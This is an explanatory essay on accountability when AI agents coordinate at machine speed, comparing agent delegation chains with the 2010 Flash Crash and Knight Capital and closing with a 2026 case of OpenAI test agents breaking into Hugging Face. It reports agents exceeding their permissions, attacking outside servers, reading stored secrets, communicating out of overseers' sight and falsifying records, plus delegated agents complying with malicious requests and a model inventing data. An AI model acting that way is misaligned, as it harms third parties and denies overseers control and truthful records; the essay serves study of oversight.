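# Accountability for AI agents that coordinate at machine speed

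## How AI agents coordinate and what accountability requires

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works towards a goal in repeated steps. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, book travel and process documents. Some agents now deal with other agents, including those of other companies, and they can exchange requests and payments faster than any employee could read them. Accountability means, roughly, that somebody has to explain an outcome and face the consequences if it was bad. This is simple enough when one person made one decision, but when several agents act between the decision and the outcome, it can be hard to establish who decided what, and sometimes whether any person decided it.

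### The agent loop and the handoff

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent plans how to make progress on its task, acts with the tools it has, observes the result, and starts again. The model does the planning. Software called the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as input. The harness can also hold an action until a person approves it. Other software, called the scaffold, supplies tools and memory. The loop lets an agent search again if its first search for a supplier fails, which a chatbot that answers once cannot do.

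Many copies of one AI model can run at the same time. Each copy, or instance, has its own context, which is the text it is processing at that moment.

A handoff is the point at which one agent passes a task, information or a result to another. Agents may do this through a structured request between programs, a message in ordinary English, or a file that both can read and change. Reid and colleagues illustrate the risk with a hypothetical contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate sentence that leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes, as it usually does, that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Reid and colleagues also cite a study in which miscoordination between agents accounted for roughly one in three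 failures of multi-agent systems.

If the second agent hands part of the work on again, the handoffs form a delegation chain, which carries authority from a principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf the first agent acts) to the agent that finally acts. Most companies have not yet built long chains. After consulting people in industry, Reid and colleagues reported that in mid-2026 businesses rarely connected agents by design. Coding was the main exception, since a coding agent may start several worker agents and divide the sub-tasks among them. But consumers' agents had begun to use companies' customer services, so a company's agent could end up dealing with a stranger's agent without the company having planned it.

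### One order across three companies

Suppose Company X needs 500 units of a component. Its purchasing agent asks Company Y's broker agent, which then asks Company Z's supplier agent for 5,000. Z's agent accepts, and payment follows within seconds, before anyone at the three companies has seen a message. Where the fault lies depends on why Y's agent asked for 5,000. It may have pooled X's request with others, sought a bulk discount, or read 500 boxes of ten as 5,000 single units.

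People who trade with one another share assumptions that would settle much of this, starting with whose word to accept. A clerk at Z who usually sold Y a few hundred units would probably telephone before shipping 5,000. Agents are less likely to check. According to Reid and colleagues, a receiving agent tends to assume that somebody has authorized the request, because developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

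*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) measured this tendency by testing six frontier models, first as single agents and then in pairs where one agent delegated to the other. In the more complex set-ups, the rate of malicious tool calls reached 65% on tasks that the same model largely refused when asked directly. Subordinate agents complied with the delegating agents' instructions, and the delegating agents behaved as if handing over the task had ended their own liability. A model has some reason to refuse harmful tasks like these, but much less reason to refuse an order for too many components.

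Agents can wrongly trust a file, just as they can a message. In mid-2025, in a public experiment called the AI Village, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. Reid and colleagues recount that four of them spent four days searching for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

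It is no clearer who must answer for the result. X's staff never dealt with Z. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes an "accountability vacuum" that may open as a chain grows longer, and points out that a user at one end cannot reasonably audit an agent several handoffs away. It suggests a "liability firebreak", which requires an agent, at set points, either to assume full liability for everything downstream or to stop and ask its human principal for renewed authority. Y's agent would have had to do one or the other before it multiplied the order by ten. Software cannot pay damages, so assuming liability presumably means that Y or an insurer has agreed to pay them.

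Accountability also requires deciding the consequences, including whether Z must take back the 4,500 surplus units, who pays the freight, whether Y loses X's business, and whether Y's agent keeps buying with the same settings. Companies with a standing contract will have settled some of these questions in writing. Agents that found each other a second ago may have no such agreement.

### Speed, volume and opacity

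The common complaint that agents move too fast for people to oversee covers three separate difficulties, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Speed is a problem when an action takes effect before anyone can review it. Even with a single order, a manager at X who reads every message carefully is too late if payment takes five seconds. A mandatory delay would solve this.

Making every order wait an hour would not solve the problem of volume. Suppose X's agents place 10,000 orders a day. At one minute each, reading them takes about 167 hours, a full working day for twenty-one people. In practice, reviewers cut corners. Reid and colleagues treat speed and volume together as "agent throughput exceeding human review". They describe how reviewers come to over-trust the output, approve by reflex after too many requests, and eventually lose the skills they would need to catch an error.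 All of this can be well under way before anything visibly goes wrong.

Even with unlimited time and staff, investigators would find the agents' actions hard to reconstruct. X's log contains a request for 500 units, while Z's contains an order from Y for 5,000. Only Y's log contains both numbers, and it may not include a reason for the change. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives a similar example, in which agent A delegates a task to agent B, B uses a third party's add-on, and the add-on queries an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records B's query but not that A began the task. The paper proposes measuring such gaps by "attribution completeness", the fraction of actions for which investigators can recover the full chain. If they could trace 50 of 200 actions all the way back, completeness would be 25%.

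Fuller logs help up to a point. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a reviewer can read it, but Reid and colleagues note that the written reasoning does not always match the strategy the model acts on.

### Four practices, three tiers

These strains bear on four practices that Reid and colleagues single out in the governance of agents.

Attribution means working out which agents and which principals caused an outcome. It can fail because the record is incomplete, or because the record is complete and nobody can tell which step was decisive. It can also fail because there was no decisive step. Say X's agent marks its need for 500 units as monthly, Z's agent quotes a discount on orders above 4,000, and Y's agent buys ten months' supply. Each of these is a reasonable thing to do. Better record-keeping deals with the first two failures, whereas in the last case one can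 only attribute the outcome to the agents as a group. (*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) goes further, with a theorem that accountability is impossible under certain formal conditions.)

Authorisation means ensuring that each agent acts with a mandate from a principal. An agent that delegates should generally pass on no more authority than it has, so an agent with a mandate to buy 500 units should not authorise another to buy 5,000. The usual way round this limit is for an agent without permission for some action to ask an agent that has it, which takes the request as legitimate. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, and it is older than AI.

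Oversight means keeping the agents' activity visible so that the people responsible for operations can interpret it and intervene. It is weaker when there is too much activity to review or the activity is hard to interpret, and it can become pointless when agents act faster than people can intervene.

Evaluation establishes whether the agents and the system they form are fit for purpose, both before deployment and throughout their use. Testing each agent individually is not enough, because some behaviour emerges only after many rounds of interaction, so evaluators also need to test the assembled system. For X, that would mean persuading Y and Z to bring their agents to a shared test environment.

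How far a company can carry out these practices alone depends on whose agents are in the chain. Reid and colleagues therefore sort deployments into tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation governs all the agents and trusts them because it deployed them itself and knows their provenance. If the purchaser, broker and supplier were three departments of X, X could read every log and stop every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept a common framework, which mediates trust between them. They may negotiate the framework among themselves or take it from a mediating party such as a marketplace. Open environments have no central authority, and counterparties distrust each other by default unless trust can be verified.

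A chain of agents can cross tiers. If X and Y have a contract but Y's agent found Z's on the open internet, the rules X negotiated don't cover Z, and the tenfold increase occurs between Y and Z. Companies can also misjudge their own tier. For example, a customer-service system designed for human customers is no longer under singular governance once a customer sends an agent instead.

### The problem of many hands

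Philosophers and political theorists worried about diluted responsibility well before AI agents existed. For public bodies, *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability: an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) builds on this definition by requiring any accountability arrangement to specify who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The forum for the 5,000 units might be a court, a marketplace operator or X's finance director, and each would demand something different.

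When many hands contribute to an outcome, it is hard to determine who is accountable for it. Thompson (1980) observed in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a modern state's decisions that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. He thought that the usual responses, which rely on hierarchy or collective responsibility, distort the idea of responsibility. His own test, restated in *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017), holds an individual responsible for an outcome insofar as her acts or omissions were a cause of it and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

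Thompson rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done the same, because if it cleared one person, it would clear all the others too, and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance does not always excuse either. An executive can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Nobody at Y foresaw this particular order, but a manager who lets an agent buy without an upper limit ought to expect an oversized order sooner or later.

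Even so, Thompson concedes that an organisation can do more damage than its members, taken together, can fairly be held responsible for. He argues that organisations should therefore appoint people in advance to monitor the organisation's structure and repair its defects, so that there is someone to blame if they neglect this work.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing. She listed it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were treating bugs as unavoidable, using the computer as a scapegoat, and software companies disclaiming liability for products they own. Cooper and colleagues, Nissenbaum among them, argue that machine learning has strengthened all four. Y's managers could try to avoid blame by saying that other firms' agents were involved, that models make mistakes, that the agent did it, or that the terms of service exclude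 such losses.

Chains of agents may make responsibility even harder to assign. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) contrasts them with human organisations, where a chain of command determines who is ultimately responsible. An orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to others, has nominal authority but sees little of its sub-agents' reasoning. A sub-agent controls the action but lacks the broader context. The paper concludes that no attribution mechanism exists inside such a system. That seems too strong in general, since Reid and colleagues regard attribution as tractable where one organisation runs all the agents and builds the right logs and identities. The conclusion is more plausible where those conditions are not met.

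### The responsibility gap

In a case of many hands, plenty of people may be partly to blame, whereas a responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody meets the usual conditions of responsibility.

The term "responsibility gap" comes from the title of Matthias (2004). He argued that responsibility requires control, and that control requires a person to know the relevant facts and be free to choose among alternatives. For ordinary machines, the operating manual transfers control from maker to user by specifying what the device will do. The user is then responsible for what happens in normal operation, and the manufacturer is responsible if the device departs from its specification. Occasionally nobody is responsible, as when a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Society treats such a loss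 as an accident and shares the cost.

Matthias feared that machines that learn during use would routinely cause harm their manufacturers could not have predicted. He imagined an elevator that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great expense to the business. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this because the elevator had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias thought society must either do without such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility that traditional concepts cannot bridge.

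His Mars technician lost control because the signal was slow, while X's purchasing manager loses it because the transaction is over too soon. But someone may still be accountable for the 5,000 units. If Y's manager omitted an order limit that any careful buyer would have set, that manager had control and neglected to use it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci deny that learning machines created the problem, since bureaucracies and corporations can produce it too, and they divide it into four:

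- A culpability gap exists when everyone involved has a legitimate excuse, as when nobody could individually have predicted or prevented a crash that involved an automated car.
- A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their own actions to one another. Their example is a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis; Y's sales manager, asked by X where the 5,000 came from, may be in the same position.
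- A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. It would arise here if X were a city council.
- An active responsibility gap concerns the future. The people who design or use a system are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it, like an engineer at Y who assumes that order limits are another department's business.

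The division is useful in practice because a compensation fund could pay X even if nobody could explain the order, and a full explanation might still leave nobody to blame. Culpability gaps also matter for safety, because people who can count on a legitimate excuse have less incentive to take care. These gaps also make victims less likely to receive compensation.

Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci class as "deflationists", do not accept that there is a problem to solve. They point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society tolerates this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this nearly begs the question, because the dispute is about whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI, as engineers have for bridges. Their reply is a good one for agents with different owners,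 because those owners may not even have agreed on when a changed quantity needs confirming.

Two later papers criticize the concept of a responsibility gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective and proposes splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) attributes the problem to how people think about responsibility rather than to any advanced technology. That may be right, but someone still has to pay for the 4,500 unwanted units.

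### Why sanctions do not deter an agent

If the investigation leads to one instance of Y's agent, punishing that instance would achieve nothing. Dismissal and lawsuits deter people because they expect to be around afterwards, with a wage, savings and a reputation to lose. An agent instance owns nothing and may run only for the length of its task, so it may have stopped before X complains. Y can start another instance from the same specification, with the same flaw. Reid and colleagues therefore count dismissal and liability among the deterrents that do not apply to agents.

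Removing an agent can still be worthwhile. The AI Village eventually banned o3 after it had invented information for months, which protected that one platform from then on. But a ban like this works more by taking out a faulty component than by deterring other agents. Telling an agent that it is accountable does not seem to be enough either. *Delegated Misalignment* tested instructions that stressed the delegating agent's accountability and found them insufficient on their own.

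Companies are different because, as Thompson remarks, one can fine an organisation or condemn its behaviour whether or not it counts as a moral agent. A sanction for the 5,000 units therefore has to reach Y, or whoever else chose and configured the agent, which requires a record connecting the instance to its principal. That connection is lost if several principals share one account, or if an agent serves many principals and the log omits which of them a given task was for. According to Reid and colleagues, mature identity standards can already close these gaps within a single company, but X needs records that belong to Y and Z.

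## The 2010 Flash Crash and the rules that followed for automated trading

Financial markets already keep the kind of record that Company X lacks. Long before AI agents existed, trading firms ran programs that dealt with strangers' programs at machine speed, meaning too fast for people to review a decision before it took effect. Each trade carried an account number that investigators could follow. Even so, after the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within 36 minutes, regulators took almost five months to publish their full findings and almost five years to charge anyone with contributing to the crash.

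### Thirty-six minutes

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), in a fully electronic market. An investor who owns shares can sell E-minis as a hedge, so that if shares fall, the gain on the futures offsets the loss.

The federal regulators of futures and shares, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash. Their staffs set out the sequence of events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that report at length.

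At 2:32 pm New York time, in an already volatile market, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The regulators did not name the group, but Mother Jones (2010) identified it as Waddell & Reed. Its selling program was designed to keep sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, the program's target would rise from 900 to 3,600.

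This rule can fail because heavy trading does not always mean there are many willing buyers. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much for long, bought some of the early contracts. They then passed the same contracts back and forth among themselves, which the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect. Each pass added to the trading volume that the fund's program used to calculate its next sales.

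Between 2:41 and 2:45:27 the E-mini fell by more than 5%. By then buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Investors who were reducing their holdings had sold more than 80,000 contracts, including about 35,000 sold by the fund's program. Investors who were adding to their holdings had bought only about 50,000.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds, without anyone at the exchange having to notice the fall and decide to intervene. The safeguard, called Stop Logic, detects cascades of stop orders, which are standing instructions to trade once the price reaches a set level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. If a cascade would move the price more than six index points, the software stops matching buyers with sellers. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders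 during the pause, and an auction then sets a new starting price.

The E-mini steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and soon began to recover. Many individual shares and exchange-traded funds (baskets of assets that trade like a share) kept falling, partly because the drop had triggered small investors' stop orders. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those securities' 2:40 prices. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back where it had started, and most securities had returned to normal prices.

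The exchanges later cancelled trades made at least 60% above or below the earlier price. This helped many people who had sold for almost nothing, but investors who had sold at 59% below the earlier price did not have their trades cancelled.

### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' explanation begins with the fund's order, but many people suspected the high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues tested that suspicion with confidential CFTC data that identified the account on each side of every E-mini trade. They selected the accounts that traded without building up large positions and divided them into High Frequency Traders and less active Market Makers. Then they measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price on 6 May and on the three days before.

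As the price fell, the relationship between holdings and price changed significantly for the Market Makers but not for the High Frequency Traders. Together the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell, so they could not have absorbed the order for long. Shortly before the pause, the High Frequency Traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further.

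This does not fully clear the high-frequency traders, because a habit that is harmless on a quiet day can do damage in a thin market. On the three earlier days, they made 34% of the purchases that accepted a seller's best price, but 58% of those just before that price rose. They were apparently taking old offers before slower traders could update them. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. In the abstract of the final version, they report only that the traders' pattern of trading did not change. The statistics cannot establish cause, because prices and holdings affect each other.

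If the finding is right, an investigator who looked for a malfunction in the fastest programs would have found little. The same could happen with the order for 5,000 components.

Other researchers disagreed about the fund's order. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the fund never submitted orders that would trade immediately at the going price. Menkveld and Yueshen, whose study Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that half of its sell orders would.

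On 21 April 2015, the CFTC (2015) made public a complaint against Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' home in London. It accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders about supply or demand. According to the complaint, Sarao's program had kept nearly $200 million of false sell orders in the E-mini market for over two hours before the crash. Hedgeweek reported that the court later found the program had changed its orders more than 81,000 times on the day of the crash, that those orders made up 20% to 29% of the sell side of the order book, and that only 81 contracts traded.

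How much Sarao's spoofing contributed to the crash is still unclear. He admitted contributing to the imbalance between buy and sell orders, but his program's orders were gone by 2:40, just before the steepest fall. He also admitted manipulating the price on at least 12 days between 2010 and 2014, according to the CFTC (2016), and only one of those was the day of the Flash Crash, so his spoofing cannot have been enough by itself to cause it. Most plausibly, it weakened the market before the fund's order, other investors' sales and the fast traders' habits made it crash. Sarao could be punished anyway because spoofing was an offence whether or not it caused a crash.

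James Moser, the CFTC's acting chief economist in 2010, told Treasury & Risk (2015) that investigators had the exchange's entire order book but did not look for spoofing because they were not thinking about it. More complete logs would therefore not have prevented the delay.

The preliminary findings are dated twelve days after the crash (SEC, 2010). The full report took almost five months, about 5,900 times as long as the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues submitted their study to a journal in December 2010, and the journal accepted it in June 2016. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 (Fortune, *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud*, 2016), and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. In January 2020, nearly ten years after the crash, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. He had already spent four months in jail. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010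 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) attributed the light sentence to his help in identifying other market cheats.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 a different kind of failure hit the US stock market, and this time the responsibility clearly lay with Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

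Knight's routing software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old function called Power Peg had once done this, using a counter to stop the small orders when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders indefinitely if activated. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the on-off flag that had activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

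When the market opened, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and set off Power Peg. Knight's software generated millions of small orders from 212 customer orders, leading to 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost it over $460 million.

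From about 8 am, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff watched a huge position build up in an account with a $2 million limit, which Knight had never connected to a control that could block orders. Technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off Power Peg on those as well. They had no instructions on when to disconnect from the market.

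Knight's trades also caused some other people to get worse prices than they otherwise would have. In 37 stocks, those trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10%. But it was clear which firm was responsible. Knight bore its own trading losses, which nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). It also paid the fine, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

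A regulation already required Knight to have controls against errors like the flood of orders, and Knight violated it by not having them. The SEC therefore did not need to find an employee who had intended or foreseen the flood. Thompson's proposal for appointed monitors relies on the same idea. A duty like this makes it less likely that an unforeseen harm will leave a responsibility gap.

### How the remedies work

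Knight broke the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash. The rule requires brokers with direct access to stock exchanges to check orders before sending them. A broker must set credit or capital limits for each customer and for itself, and its systems must block any order that would exceed them. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. If Knight had tied its $2 million limit to such a block, its systems would have blocked further orders soon after the market opened, before anyone had worked out what was wrong.

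Brokers have these duties even when customers run their own trading programs under the broker's identifier, so a firm known to the exchange is responsible for every program. The broker's chief executive must also certify each year that the controls comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that, because of a drafting error, confirmed only that the firm had "processes" for complying.

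Knight is also the best evidence of the rule's limits, because the rule made it easy to hold the firm to account but did not prevent the loss. The rule had been in force for over a year when Power Peg restarted, and Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met it. The staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In a smaller accident in October 2011, a trading desk had used leftover test data to generate live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not investigate further. The case against Knight was the first that the SEC brought under the rule, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*.

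Such a rule might not have stopped the Flash Crash either. It covers shares and other securities but not futures, and the fund intended to sell 75,000 futures contracts. Limits at each firm are much better at catching that firm's own mistakes than harm from many firms' permitted orders.

Trading halts deal with that second problem because they respond to market conditions, whoever caused them. The best-known example is the five-second pause of 2010. In a response to the regulators' report, reposted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), CME credited the pause with giving traders time to supply the orders that led to the recovery. It urged regulators to require similar pauses elsewhere, with uniform price limits for shares and the futures and options based on them. The timing fits CME's account, but CME was praising its own system, and one episode cannot show that prices would have kept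 falling without the pause. CME also had a point about uniform limits, since shares kept collapsing after the E-mini had stopped falling.

US stock exchanges have since adopted price bands, known as "limit up-limit down". A 2026 SEC release describes how the bands prevent trades in an individual share outside a specified range, with trading pauses to allow for larger price moves that are justified. The range is set around the share's recent average price. For a large company it has typically been 5% either way, so a share that has averaged $100 over the last five minutes cannot trade below $95. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Under a separate rule, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day.

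The price bands prevent trades at absurd prices like those of 2010 almost by definition, but it is less clear whether they calm a market. On 24 August 2015 they triggered more than a thousand pauses, many of them in exchange-traded funds, and pauses in some securities made it harder to price others. The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020. Trading resumed in an orderly way, but nobody can observe what the market would have done without the halts.

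In 2012 the SEC told the stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database of orders in US shares and listed options. Brokers and exchanges report when they receive, pass on or change an order, and when it trades or lapses, using codes that identify the broker and the customer. An investigator can therefore follow one order across several firms, as X would like to do with its request for 500 units. In 2010 regulators had to combine data from separate exchanges to trace an order this way. The industry has long argued over the database's cost and how much personal information it should hold.

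The audit trail does not stop trades, and it leaves out futures, so it would contain neither the fund's E-mini sales nor Sarao's orders. Investigators had CME's records of those from the start. Moser's experience suggests that a complete record speeds up an investigation mainly when people already know what pattern to search for.

### What the markets shared

All these remedies depend on arrangements that existed before 2010. Under Reid and colleagues' tiers, a stock or futures market is a federated setting, whereas agents whose owners don't know each other usually meet in an open one.

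Markets admit programs only through registered firms. Although Sarao worked alone in another country, investigators could connect his orders to him once they looked. On the open internet, someone can start an agent under a new account, use it for an hour and abandon it. No broker has checked the agent's limits or has to answer for what it does.

Traders also share a rulebook. CME required its users to enter orders in good faith, intending to trade. That rule made Sarao's conduct wrong, even though cancelling a single order is normal. Suppose Y's agent asks ten suppliers to reserve 5,000 units each, then cancels nine of the reservations. A supplier who turned away other customers might call that cheating, while Y might call it shopping around. Unless the companies have agreed on terms, they may have to wait for a court to decide.

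In a futures trade, a clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, and it collects collateral from both, so a trader gets paid even if the original counterparty goes bankrupt. No clearing house protects Z if Y's agent orders the components and Y then disappears. A payment company may reverse a charge or hold money until delivery, but this protects only its own customers and covers only the payment.

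Finally, CME could halt the whole E-mini market because every trade went through its system. Agents that meet online may use several model providers, websites and payment services, each of which can block only the activity on its own service. The exchanges could also cancel trades afterwards, but there is no equivalent remedy once an agent has published a confidential file.

An automatic halt also needs something to measure. CME's software could act within a second because every trade had a price and the exchange had decided beforehand that a jump of six points was too much. Exchanges of messages, files and requests for work between agents often have no such number, so proposals for automated enforcement need a substitute.

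## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. But about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

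This should have been an easier case than the Flash Crash, because OpenAI had built the models, started every agent and owned the system they ran on. Reid and colleagues call this arrangement singular governance. Yet OpenAI did not learn that its agents were the intruders until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each received software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, as proof that it had succeeded. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. About 95% of the agents in the break-in ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public.

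The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often agents in ordinary use would behave this way, though it is better evidence of how well a company can notice and stop its own agents. In a later test, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its products.

### Two timelines

The table sets the agents' actions beside those of people at the two companies.

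| Date (2026) | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in an internal software store, asking for a missing file. Others find such notes and write their own. | – |
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet without permission. | Around this date, a team at OpenAI sees an agent using the message board, and some of the forbidden internet access. |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator access to the software store. | A security alert leads staff to the message board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
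| 4–6 July | Heavy traffic from agents crashes the store. | Staff discover the administrator access, shut the store down on 5 July and rebuild it, which erases the messages. |
| 7–8 July | Agents set up new message boards, including the main one late on 8 July. | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests on 7 July. |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posts them to the board. | – |
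| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems. | Hugging Face cuts them off on 13 July. |
| 16–17 July | – | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data are affected. |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network. | An alert at 12:03 UTC starts an investigation. Staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37. |
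| 20–21 July | – | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in on 20 July and says so publicly the next day. |

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the break-in, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* pointed out. One team saw the message board in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. The staff who followed up the alert of 27 June worked out that agents were using the software store to communicate and to move through the network, but they let the test continue. The responders of 5 July closed the hole they had found, but according to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not know that the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered.

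So people inside the company knew about the board, but the leaders who handled the July response did not. This is the problem of many hands within a single firm. Thompson would not excuse the leaders for their ignorance if they should have expected warnings of this kind to get lost. OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August. Its technical report says that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says "should have". Neither explains why the on-call staff thought it safe to continue in June.

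Machine speed played a smaller part than one might expect. The break-in came two months after the first note, so people had ample time to meet, and events moved too fast for them only at the end. On 11 July, an agent first got a Hugging Face server to reveal confidential data at 04:38 UTC, and by 05:04 agents had posted working credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems to the board. The first command ran on a Hugging Face server at 16:07. In less than 13 hours after that, the agents went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access in several.

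The response on 19 July was also slower than in 2010, when CME's software paused the E-mini market without waiting for anyone to investigate. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

### What the investigators examined

OpenAI invited two outside organisations to study the agents' behaviour: METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

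METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on two sets of records. One is a copy of the main message board, to which agents sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. The other is about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. The figure of 700 attackers is an estimate, because the investigators had an AI model read the transcripts and pick out the agents that took part.

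To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It found the action for 93 messages and the probable author of six more. This check is close to the "attribution completeness" that *Auditable Agents* proposes, but it traces a message only to an agent, not along a whole delegation chain.

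The result had been much worse with the roughly 285 transcripts available during the first two visits. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, and by its own check they contained only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. The investigators did not learn that agents had falsified some of their records until the third visit, when OpenAI supplied a much fuller set of transcripts.

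### How the agents organised themselves

The main board began when an agent posted a message asking for ideas. It had concluded that its task was impossible because the flaw it had to use could not reveal the flag. Within three hours, 53 agents had written more than a thousand messages.

The next morning an agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The board's founder sent it a file of notes, and it took over the research. It gave out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Nobody at OpenAI had approved the projects, so these delegation chains did not carry a principal's authority.

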